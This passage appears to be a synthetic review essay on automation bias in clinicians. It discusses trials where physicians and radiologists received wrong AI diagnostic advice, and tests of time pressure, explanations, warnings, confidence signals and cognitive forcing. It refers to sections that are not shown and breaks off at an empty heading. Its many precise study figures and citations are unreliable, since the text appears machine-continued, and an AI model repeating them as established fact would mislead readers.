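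This policy is more permissive than the previous one. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the 2022 guidance explicitly treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list. Single answers still fail the third criterion, so the FDA could resume enforcement without reinterpreting the law. The law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), adds that the agency hasn't defined how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

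That gap matters because a developer will often have to rely on the software's own estimate that the alternatives are improbable. In the pneumonia example, the software would have wrongly scored asthma as improbable. However, the old policy gave developers a reason to add unlikely diagnoses to a single good one to make a list, and the new policy weakens that incentive.

The third criterion concerns the form of the output, so a list of ten diagnoses can meet it even if the right one is missing. A system that accepted only listed diagnoses would be harder to reconcile with the guidance, because it would overrule the professional's judgement whenever the professional knew the right diagnosis but the list omitted it.

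## Trials in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

In the trial by Harada and colleagues, half of the software's lists left out the right diagnosis. Other researchers have shown clinicians a single wrong answer, sometimes one prepared for the study, and found that many followed it. To know how much harm the advice caused, we also need to know how often the same clinicians would have been wrong without it, and not every study measured this.

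### Comparing wrong advice with right advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the system was simulated. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

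The 60-point gap for the least experienced radiologists includes both the harm from wrong advice and any benefit from right advice. If these radiologists would have graded 50% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions added 30 points and wrong ones took away 30. If they would have graded 70% correctly, wrong suggestions took away 50. We can't tell which is closer because the researchers didn't compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

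Some of the gap is probably due to correct suggestions helping the radiologists. With that help, the least experienced did almost as well as the most experienced, which would be surprising if they had been working alone.

The radiologists could enter any grade on a short scale, so the effort of finding a better label can't explain why they followed the wrong suggestions. But the final grades don't show whether a radiologist doubted a suggestion before adopting it.

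*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

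The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with inserted errors and 90.5% in the group with error-free advice. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the first group still got good advice on three of the six cases. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on those three, they were right only about 62% of the time on the three with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Some physicians may never have read the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

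Both groups diagnosed the same cases, so the difference can't be due to harder cases in one group. But this trial had no unaided group either. Its registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists only two groups, both with access to ChatGPT.

A separate trial in Pakistan gives a rough idea of the missing baseline. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model scored 71.4%. These scores cover the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. On a similar measure, the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues scored 73.3% with inserted errors and 84.9% without them. The same calculation as before gives about 62% for the cases with errors, which, taken at face value, is much better than the 42.6% scored without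 AI advice.

This is possible because graders gave physicians points for naming plausible alternatives, listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and proposing next steps, so a recommendation with a serious error could still contain a lot of useful material. However, the two trials aren't closely comparable. Physicians with an unaltered language model scored 13 points lower in one trial than in the other, so the 42.6% may also be too low for the physicians whom Qazi and colleagues recruited. Their trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but leaves open whether it is worse than no advice.

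It also leaves open what the physicians noticed. The trial's entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, and says that the researchers would infer uncritical acceptance from differences in scores. But a physician could also lose points by recognising an error and then failing to work out the right diagnosis. (Training clearly didn't make these physicians immune, and researchers including Sheikh and Alizai have since tested a behavioural nudge on AI-trained physicians.)

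### How much of the gap is harm

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians first answered each question alone, which provided a baseline. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model and cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer.

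Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 harmful reversals. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

The published counts are detailed enough to work out accuracy separately for right and wrong advice:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) |
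| Physician right afterwards | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) |

Someone who looked only at the final answers would see a gap of about 56 points between right and wrong advice. It has three parts:

$$\underbrace{(89.6-73.4)}_{\text{benefit of right advice}} + \underbrace{(73.4-52.2)}_{\text{harder questions}} + \underbrace{(52.2-33.7)}_{\text{harm from wrong advice}} = 16.2 + 21.2 + 18.5$$

Harm from bad advice accounts for only about a third of the gap. The largest part exists because the questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians. These proportions needn't hold for mammograms or for ChatGPT's recommendations, and difficulty doesn't contribute to the gap in the trial by Qazi and colleagues because both groups saw the same cases. But the example shows how misleading it can be to attribute the whole gap to bad advice.

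Wrong advice still did harm. Physicians began with the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, and abandoned it in 17 of them (35%). They also switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 cases in which CORA had agreed with them, bringing the total to 23 harmful reversals. Reconsidering can therefore introduce errors by itself, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate its effect from CORA's.

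### Advice that the control group couldn't see

Asking for a first answer is harder during a live consultation, because the advice changes as the patient talks. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a different control. Their AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated diagnoses, but showed them in only some consultations, chosen at random. The researchers could then check how often physicians who couldn't see the suggestions made the same mistakes as the assistant.

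Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty. Physicians could examine the patient and use simple tests, but could not order scans or laboratory work, or look anything up.

| | Suggestions displayed | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| Assistant's main suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
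| Physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

Physicians in the control group, who never saw the wrong suggestion, reached the same diagnosis 40.4% of the time, so the 56.9% figure overstates the share of physicians whom the assistant misled. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, displaying the suggestion was associated with a rise of 17 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the confidence interval, which ran from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 37, is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

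Wrong suggestions seem to have influenced physicians about as much as right ones. When the assistant was right, physicians matched it in 82% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and 64% if they couldn't, a difference of 18 points. The unadjusted difference for wrong suggestions was 16 points. If physicians had been good at spotting the assistant's errors, the difference should have been much bigger for right suggestions than for wrong ones.

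The wrong suggestions that physicians saw may have mostly replaced right diagnoses. With suggestions displayed, physicians' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, and in 73 of these it matched a right suggestion. That leaves about 6 right diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the displayed suggestion was wrong (12%). The same subtraction gives about 14 out of 47 (30%) when the wrong suggestion was hidden. Wrong diagnoses other than the suggested one made up around 30% in both groups. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, which uses small numbers and ignores that the same 13 physicians supplied all the data.

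The random assignment also protects this comparison less than it might seem to. The assistant suggested questions for the physician to ask, and its diagnoses depended on the conversation. Displaying its output could therefore change which consultations it got wrong. (The author affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

Overall, the assistant helped physicians. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 75% of consultations with suggestions displayed and 65% without. The benefit was greatest in the hardest quarter of cases, while in the easiest quarter physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant. But the researchers defined difficulty by how well physicians had done without suggestions, so a case on which unassisted physicians did badly by chance would count as hard, and the assistant would seem to help with it. Cusacovich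 and colleagues treat the pattern across difficulty levels as a hypothesis for later studies.

The physicians submitted only their final diagnoses, so the study didn't measure whether they recognised a wrong suggestion. The transcripts might help show this, since a physician who doubts a suggestion may ask questions to test it. The researchers used the transcripts to check whether the simulated patients had behaved as instructed.

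Another way to get a baseline is to have the same people read the same images with and without AI. Nine readers did this with 20 brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The AI sometimes flagged a harmless feature, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches off, as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

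In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false AI alarms as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% with and without AI. The least experienced radiologists in the mammography study were also the most likely to err after a bad suggestion, but that study couldn't show how much of the difference would have existed without AI. The aneurysm study did measure readers without AI, so it is better evidence that experience protects against bad advice, though each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

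Readers rated their suspicion on a scale rather than answering yes or no. A reader who moved one step away from "unremarkable" may have thought the AI was probably wrong but not wanted to rule out an aneurysm, which can be a reasonable response to a warning about a dangerous condition. The share of unremarkable ratings therefore shows that the AI influenced readers, but not how many believed it.

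### When rejecting the advice was the mistake

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, studied an AI system that got the main diagnosis right in 95 of 100 images. Three professors of ear medicine and ten residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed the images first without AI and then, three months later, with its suggestions. The gap in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues was only two weeks.

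The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's on 499 occasions:

| Response to the AI's suggestion | Number | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 395 | 379 (95.9%) |
| Rejected | 104 | 33 (31.7%) |

Clinicians rejected the AI's suggestion in 104 cases. They kept their own first diagnosis in 90 of these and chose a third diagnosis in the other 14. Most of the rejections were mistakes, and junior residents were right in only 8 of their 48.

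With AI suggestions, the clinicians were right 90% of the time overall, but they would have been right 95% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Professors accepted only 66% of the suggestions they had initially disagreed with, while senior residents accepted 84%, and the professors ended up less accurate (89.7% compared with 93.8%). A warning that made all of these clinicians more sceptical could easily have reduced their accuracy.

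However, the reference answers may have favoured the AI. The training and test images came from the same hospital, and two ear specialists labelled all of them. The researchers kept only images on which both specialists agreed. This removed ambiguous cases, and the AI could also learn any habits the two specialists shared. The professors were right only 79% of the time without AI, perhaps partly because they drew the line between diagnoses differently from the specialists. If so, some of their rejections of the AI's advice may have been defensible disagreements counted as errors.

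Clinicians in the study changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones between the two sessions, but the AI's suggestion differed from the first diagnosis in only 13 of these cases. In the other 33, the suggestion matched the clinician's correct diagnosis, and Yi and colleagues attribute those changes to ordinary inconsistency. Counting all 46 as harm from the AI, without checking what it had suggested, would more than triple the estimate, and some of the 13 may also be due to inconsistency.

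The clinicians resisted bad advice about as often as the dermatologists did, even though one of the two studies included few rejections that turned out well. Based on the published counts, the clinicians' first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong between 41 and 46 times. The clinicians reversed 13 of these diagnoses, about 30%, compared with 35% in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

Yi and colleagues did not assess how clinicians weighed the suggestions. Clinicians had up to a minute per image but almost never used all of it. The median time was 3 seconds, with or without AI, so most probably didn't stop to look for the reason behind a disagreement.

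### Signs of what clinicians noticed

Eye tracking can show whether radiologists looked at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also had shorter gazes and fewer fixations on these cases. A radiologist who barely looks at a tumour is more likely to have missed the AI's error than to have noticed it and accepted it anyway. But gaze is an imperfect measure, because a radiologist can look straight at a tumour without recognising it.

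The dermatologists' ratings of CORA's citations offer another clue. CORA was wrong and the physician initially right on 48 occasions:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 15 |
| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 2 |

Nearly all of the physicians who abandoned a right answer had just said that a citation supported the wrong one, so they seem to have changed their minds rather than knowingly accepted an error. The two reversals in the bottom row are the best candidates for knowing acceptance, but the physicians were rating the citations and might have found CORA's answer convincing for other reasons.

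The study doesn't show that citations caused the reversals, because the researchers never varied the citations and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the citations more generously and would also have been more likely to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this by pairing right and wrong answers with citations that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic, and by showing some answers without citations.

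Physicians may also have read the citations more carefully than they would at work, because they had to rate every passage before continuing and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers withheld the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation wouldn't affect the ratings. In ordinary use, a physician might see a respected guideline's name next to a wrong answer and never open the passage.

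The 44 cases in which both the physician and CORA were wrong are the most relevant to experts who lack a better answer. None ended with a right final answer, even though the right answer was always among the multiple-choice options. In 21 of these cases, the physician said that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but still either kept their own first wrong answer or chose another wrong option.

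These 44 cases also suggest that CORA's advice, rather than a second look, produced most of the improvement in accuracy. If a second look had been enough, at least a few of the 44 should have ended with the right answer. But the wrong advice may have made a right answer less likely, and the questions were probably difficult.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust separately from acceptance. In this online pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was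 right and gained or lost points accordingly.

The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and at least 83% of the right ones. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. People may sometimes accept recommendations they distrust, which would be evidence that they notice some errors but let them stand.

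But the averages would look the same if nobody had done this. Suppose participants gave high ratings to every recommendation they accepted and low ratings to every one they rejected. They rejected more of the wrong recommendations, so average trust in those would still be lower. The trust score also includes the question about acting on the recommendation, which nearly repeats asking whether the person accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues say their results don't establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them. A more direct test would compare how many wrong and how many right recommendations people accepted despite giving them a low trust rating.

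The study had no unaided group, so it can't show how many participants would have reached the wrong diagnosis alone. Participants also didn't need to replace a bad recommendation with a better one. Their decisions were correct about 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation, so they had some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Participants kept accepting wrong recommendations despite regular feedback that the AI was often mistaken. This may be weak evidence about experts, however, because most participants were nurses, who don't usually make such diagnoses independently, and the researchers recruited them through a paid online panel without checking their credentials. Half of the participants also had only 45 seconds per case. The researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, but excluding these raises the share of wrong recommendations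 accepted only slightly, to 52%.

Specialists may behave differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice and generally preferred their own judgement. Choudhury and colleagues also note that a choice between accepting and rejecting leaves out much of what clinicians do with real advice. In earlier research they cite, intensive-care clinicians often followed part of an AI treatment recommendation, rejected another part or delayed acting on it.

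## Experiments on time pressure, explanations and warnings

Clinicians may follow bad advice more often when they are short of time, and less often if the software explains its advice, warns them about errors or makes them decide first. Researchers have tested all these ideas, but two of the main tests used students and paid online workers.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Pathologists usually estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because counting them takes too long. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to do this for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Both times, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors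 on the rest.

| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Harmful reversals | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those reversals | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not change the number of harmful reversals, but Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more severe, because the average error in these cases rose by 8 points. The evidence for this is weak because the errors varied a lot and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. A rough test that treats the 38 reversals as independent gives a p-value of about 0.19.

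The AI reduced the experts' average error, but harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. This happened because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the 25% threshold for the DNA test, and only estimates that crossed it counted as reversals.

### How much the experts relied on the AI

The reliance figures in the table use the variant of the weight of advice that stays between 0 and 1. Rosbach and colleagues also estimated the weight with a regression, which finds the values of *b* that best predict the final estimates:

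$$\text{final estimate} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{own estimate} + b_2 \times \text{AI's estimate}$$

Across all the images, the weight was 0.55 on the expert's own estimate and 0.44 on the AI's, so the model predicts a final estimate 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate is 10 points higher. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one.

Both methods may overstate reliance, because people don't give the same estimate every time. Suppose an expert says 20% in the first round and would have said 30% two weeks later without the AI. If the AI's estimate is 40%, the expert gets a reliance score of 0.5 even if they never looked at it. The regression can also overstate reliance because the AI's estimate contains some information about the image, so it helps predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert ignores it. Experts are probably less consistent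 when they have to hurry, which could explain some of the increase under time pressure. A second round without the AI would have shown how much of the increase was due to this inconsistency.

Even if the increase is real, it may be sensible, because the countdown made the experts' unaided errors about 13% larger but didn't affect the AI. Under the earlier formula for combining two independent estimates, a best weight on the AI of 50% without a time limit would rise to about 56% with one, which is about the same increase as in the table.

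Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical, and a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues that found the opposite. One possible reason is that advice takes time to use. A pathologist can read a percentage in a moment, but a hurried physician may skip a page of text from a language model.

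A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a heavy workload. A pathologist with a long queue can still spend an extra minute on a difficult sample, which the participants couldn't do.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The researchers grouped participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The predicted difference between the lowest and highest bands is therefore 0.18, but only two participants were in the lowest band. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale.

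Confidence in the AI-assisted estimates had the opposite association, with reliance rising by 0.08 per point. Participants rated their confidence when they submitted an estimate, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than the other way round.

The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts couldn't fully disregard bad estimates even when they had probably recognised them as unreliable. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask the experts what they thought of each estimate. But an expert who doubts a percentage and has no better one can at least enter a compromise, which a clinician choosing between codes can't do.

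### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians see when an AI's answer is based on bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard AI's predictions and three with predictions from an AI that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

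Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, so there was no sign that explanations made people reject good advice. The biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, which was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so explanations might prevent more than half of the loss in accuracy.

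The failure is surprising because some explanations made the AI's mistake quite plain. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps clinicians didn't understand what the highlighting meant, or thought the diagnosis might be right anyway. Even a clinician who understands that the AI relied on the wrong part of an X-ray still has to diagnose the patient.

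Explanations may also add little when the advice is mostly good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction and 88.5% accurate when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

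*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) looked at whether physicians use explanations to check unsafe advice. Nineteen intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated hospital room and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation, and could change their prescriptions.

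The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, fixing their gaze on it an average of 962 times per scenario, compared with 704 when the advice was safe. This suggests they often noticed something odd. But the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, and the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. There was no clear relation between how useful physicians said an explanation was and how much they looked at it.

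By contrast, radiologists in the mammography study described earlier looked less carefully when the AI wrongly reported no cancer. A strange dose probably attracts more attention than a report of no cancer.

Written explanations can be more persuasive than highlighted images, which is a problem when the answer is wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice, and people with more clinical experience were more resistant to it. This is encouraging for specialists working in their own field, but a physician coding an unfamiliar kind of record may have little relevant experience.

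### Warnings about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants how often an AI made mistakes. In their first experiment, 175 university students, with an average age of 18.5, pretended to be clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. The diagnosis depended on whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells.

The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples. The ten it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and the rest light. It was right about the samples with 60% dark cells, which were about as hard to judge. Comparing the two kinds of sample therefore shows whether a warning also made students reject good advice.

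| What students read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the reversed samples, when the AI was right | Errors on the 40/60 samples after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |

Students who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made less than half as many errors on the bad recommendations as students who read nothing about accuracy. This difference was statistically significant only in the later trials with AI. The two groups did about equally well on the good recommendations. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

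The warning may have worked by reminding students to look at each sample for themselves. It doesn't seem to have worked by giving them a more accurate picture of the AI. Students who read nothing about its accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, the closest of the three groups to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice most often.

In a second experiment, a general message that AI can make mistakes also reduced the harm from bad advice. In a third experiment, people who had AI advice and a warning still made more errors than a group that worked without AI.

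A one-sentence warning takes almost no time to read, but acting on it can take much longer. The students could check the AI by comparing two colours, and if it was wrong, the only other answer was right. Physicians rarely have such an easy check. A clinician who has already noticed an error but doesn't know the right diagnosis learns nothing new from a warning. A warning could also lead specialists to reject good advice, as the ear clinicians studied by Yi and colleagues often did.

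### Confidence signals

Unlike a general warning, a confidence signal shows clinicians which cases to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the recommendations.

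One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. The researchers based the rating on the average from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a large effect. In an earlier trial with a different model, inserted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 12 points. By contrast, annotators in the experiment by Levy and colleagues mostly ignored the confidence flags on their labels. Perhaps physicians paid attention because they had six cases to diagnose instead of hundreds of phrases to label. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped.

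The 7.6 points are an average over good and bad recommendations, which matters because half of the recommendations were bad. If the signals had no effect on the good ones, they raised scores on the bad ones by about 15 points. But they might also have made physicians doubt good advice. Suppose they lowered scores by 2 points when the advice was good and raised them by 17.2 when it was bad, which gives the same average. In a hospital where only 5% of recommendations are bad, the net effect would be a loss:

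$$0.05 \times 17.2 - 0.95 \times 2 \approx -1 \text{ point}$$

The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch. ChatGPT didn't make these mistakes, so there is no special reason to expect another model to make them. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar material, and the light would then be green when it should be red.

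The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high.

A physician can read a red light quickly but must still find another diagnosis. The light won't help much if the physician already suspected the error and can't think of a better diagnosis. It might help a physician who knows the right answer but fears blame for overriding the AI, because they could point to the red light afterwards. A green light on a wrong answer would make overriding it harder to defend.

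Some clinicians seem to follow an AI's risk estimate over their own reading of an image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, radiology residents graded breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the correct grade changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong grade with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

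These residents had graded the image correctly, so they hadn't simply failed to see what was in it. But they may not have believed that the AI was wrong. A resident who thinks a lump is probably harmless could reasonably order another test as a precaution after seeing a high risk estimate. It is harder to justify cancelling a necessary test because the estimate was low.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

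Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with AI advice. One made participants decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to request it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

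The participants were 199 paid online workers. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
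| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient, when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the harm from bad advice, but people who received it still did much worse than those without AI. Judging from the averages, cognitive forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy with good advice from about 72% to 67%. This offset most of the gain on bad advice, so overall accuracy was almost the same.

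The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or asking for advice. Participants also found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex than those that showed advice immediately. People generally did better on the bad advice with designs they liked less, so it could be hard to persuade busy clinicians to use those designs.

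The benefit was much smaller when participants also had to choose the best replacement. On the questions where the AI erred, only 18% of full answers were right without AI, compared with 3% with immediate advice and 9% with cognitive forcing. In both groups with AI, about two-thirds of answers were wrong in some way other than following the AI. Making people think first can only protect right answers they already know.

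In more recent studies, specialists have often answered before seeing the AI's advice, usually so that researchers could measure how the advice changed their answers. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell whether answering first made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

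In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms, then reassessed them with an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed a grade, the reasons were fairly evenly divided between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust in the AI. So even people who have already given their own answer may defer to the AI without looking at the image again.

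Asking for more detail in the first answer may not help either. In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, students had to select visible features, such as bony growths, before making their first diagnosis, but these diagnoses were no more accurate than in the session without this step. The students had no medical training, and a feature checklist might help someone who knows how to use it. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, also cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

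The total time added depends on how many decisions a person has to make. An extra 30 seconds is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but 30 seconds per phrase would add 50 minutes to a note with 100 phrases to label. Deciding first also loses much of the time that suggestions save, because the expert has to do the whole task alone before seeing them.

However, if the software made a clinician coding "echo" search for a label before showing its list, they would probably have found "echocardiogram" already. Once they noticed that "ultrasonography" was wrong, rejecting it would take no further effort. But they would also have to search for the many phrases whose right label was on the list. A physician who can't identify a disease would gain much less from deciding first, because their first answer would be a guess.

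## Records of how experts treated wrong outputs in working systems

People in an experiment usually know that a wrong answer won't hurt anyone. Records from working systems show what experts do when a wrong answer could cause harm. Few include a reference answer, so an organisation that can easily count how often its staff override the software seldom knows how often an override was needed.

### Why an override rate proves little

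Suppose staff in three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations from a machine and override 50 of them (5%). The numbers below are invented.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff notice | 46 | 50 | 240 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 5 | 5 | 5 |
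| Wrong recommendations that stand | 5 | 255 | 255 |

Office A has good software and attentive staff. Office B has poor software, and its staff miss most of the errors. Office C's staff notice most of the errors but let 195 of them stand, perhaps because every override needs a form and a manager's signature. The override rate can't distinguish these offices, and a count of the errors that stood would not distinguish B from C.

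Records are more useful when someone later established which outputs were wrong, for example after a software fault was discovered or specialists rechecked old cases.

### Faulty risk scores on a child welfare hotline

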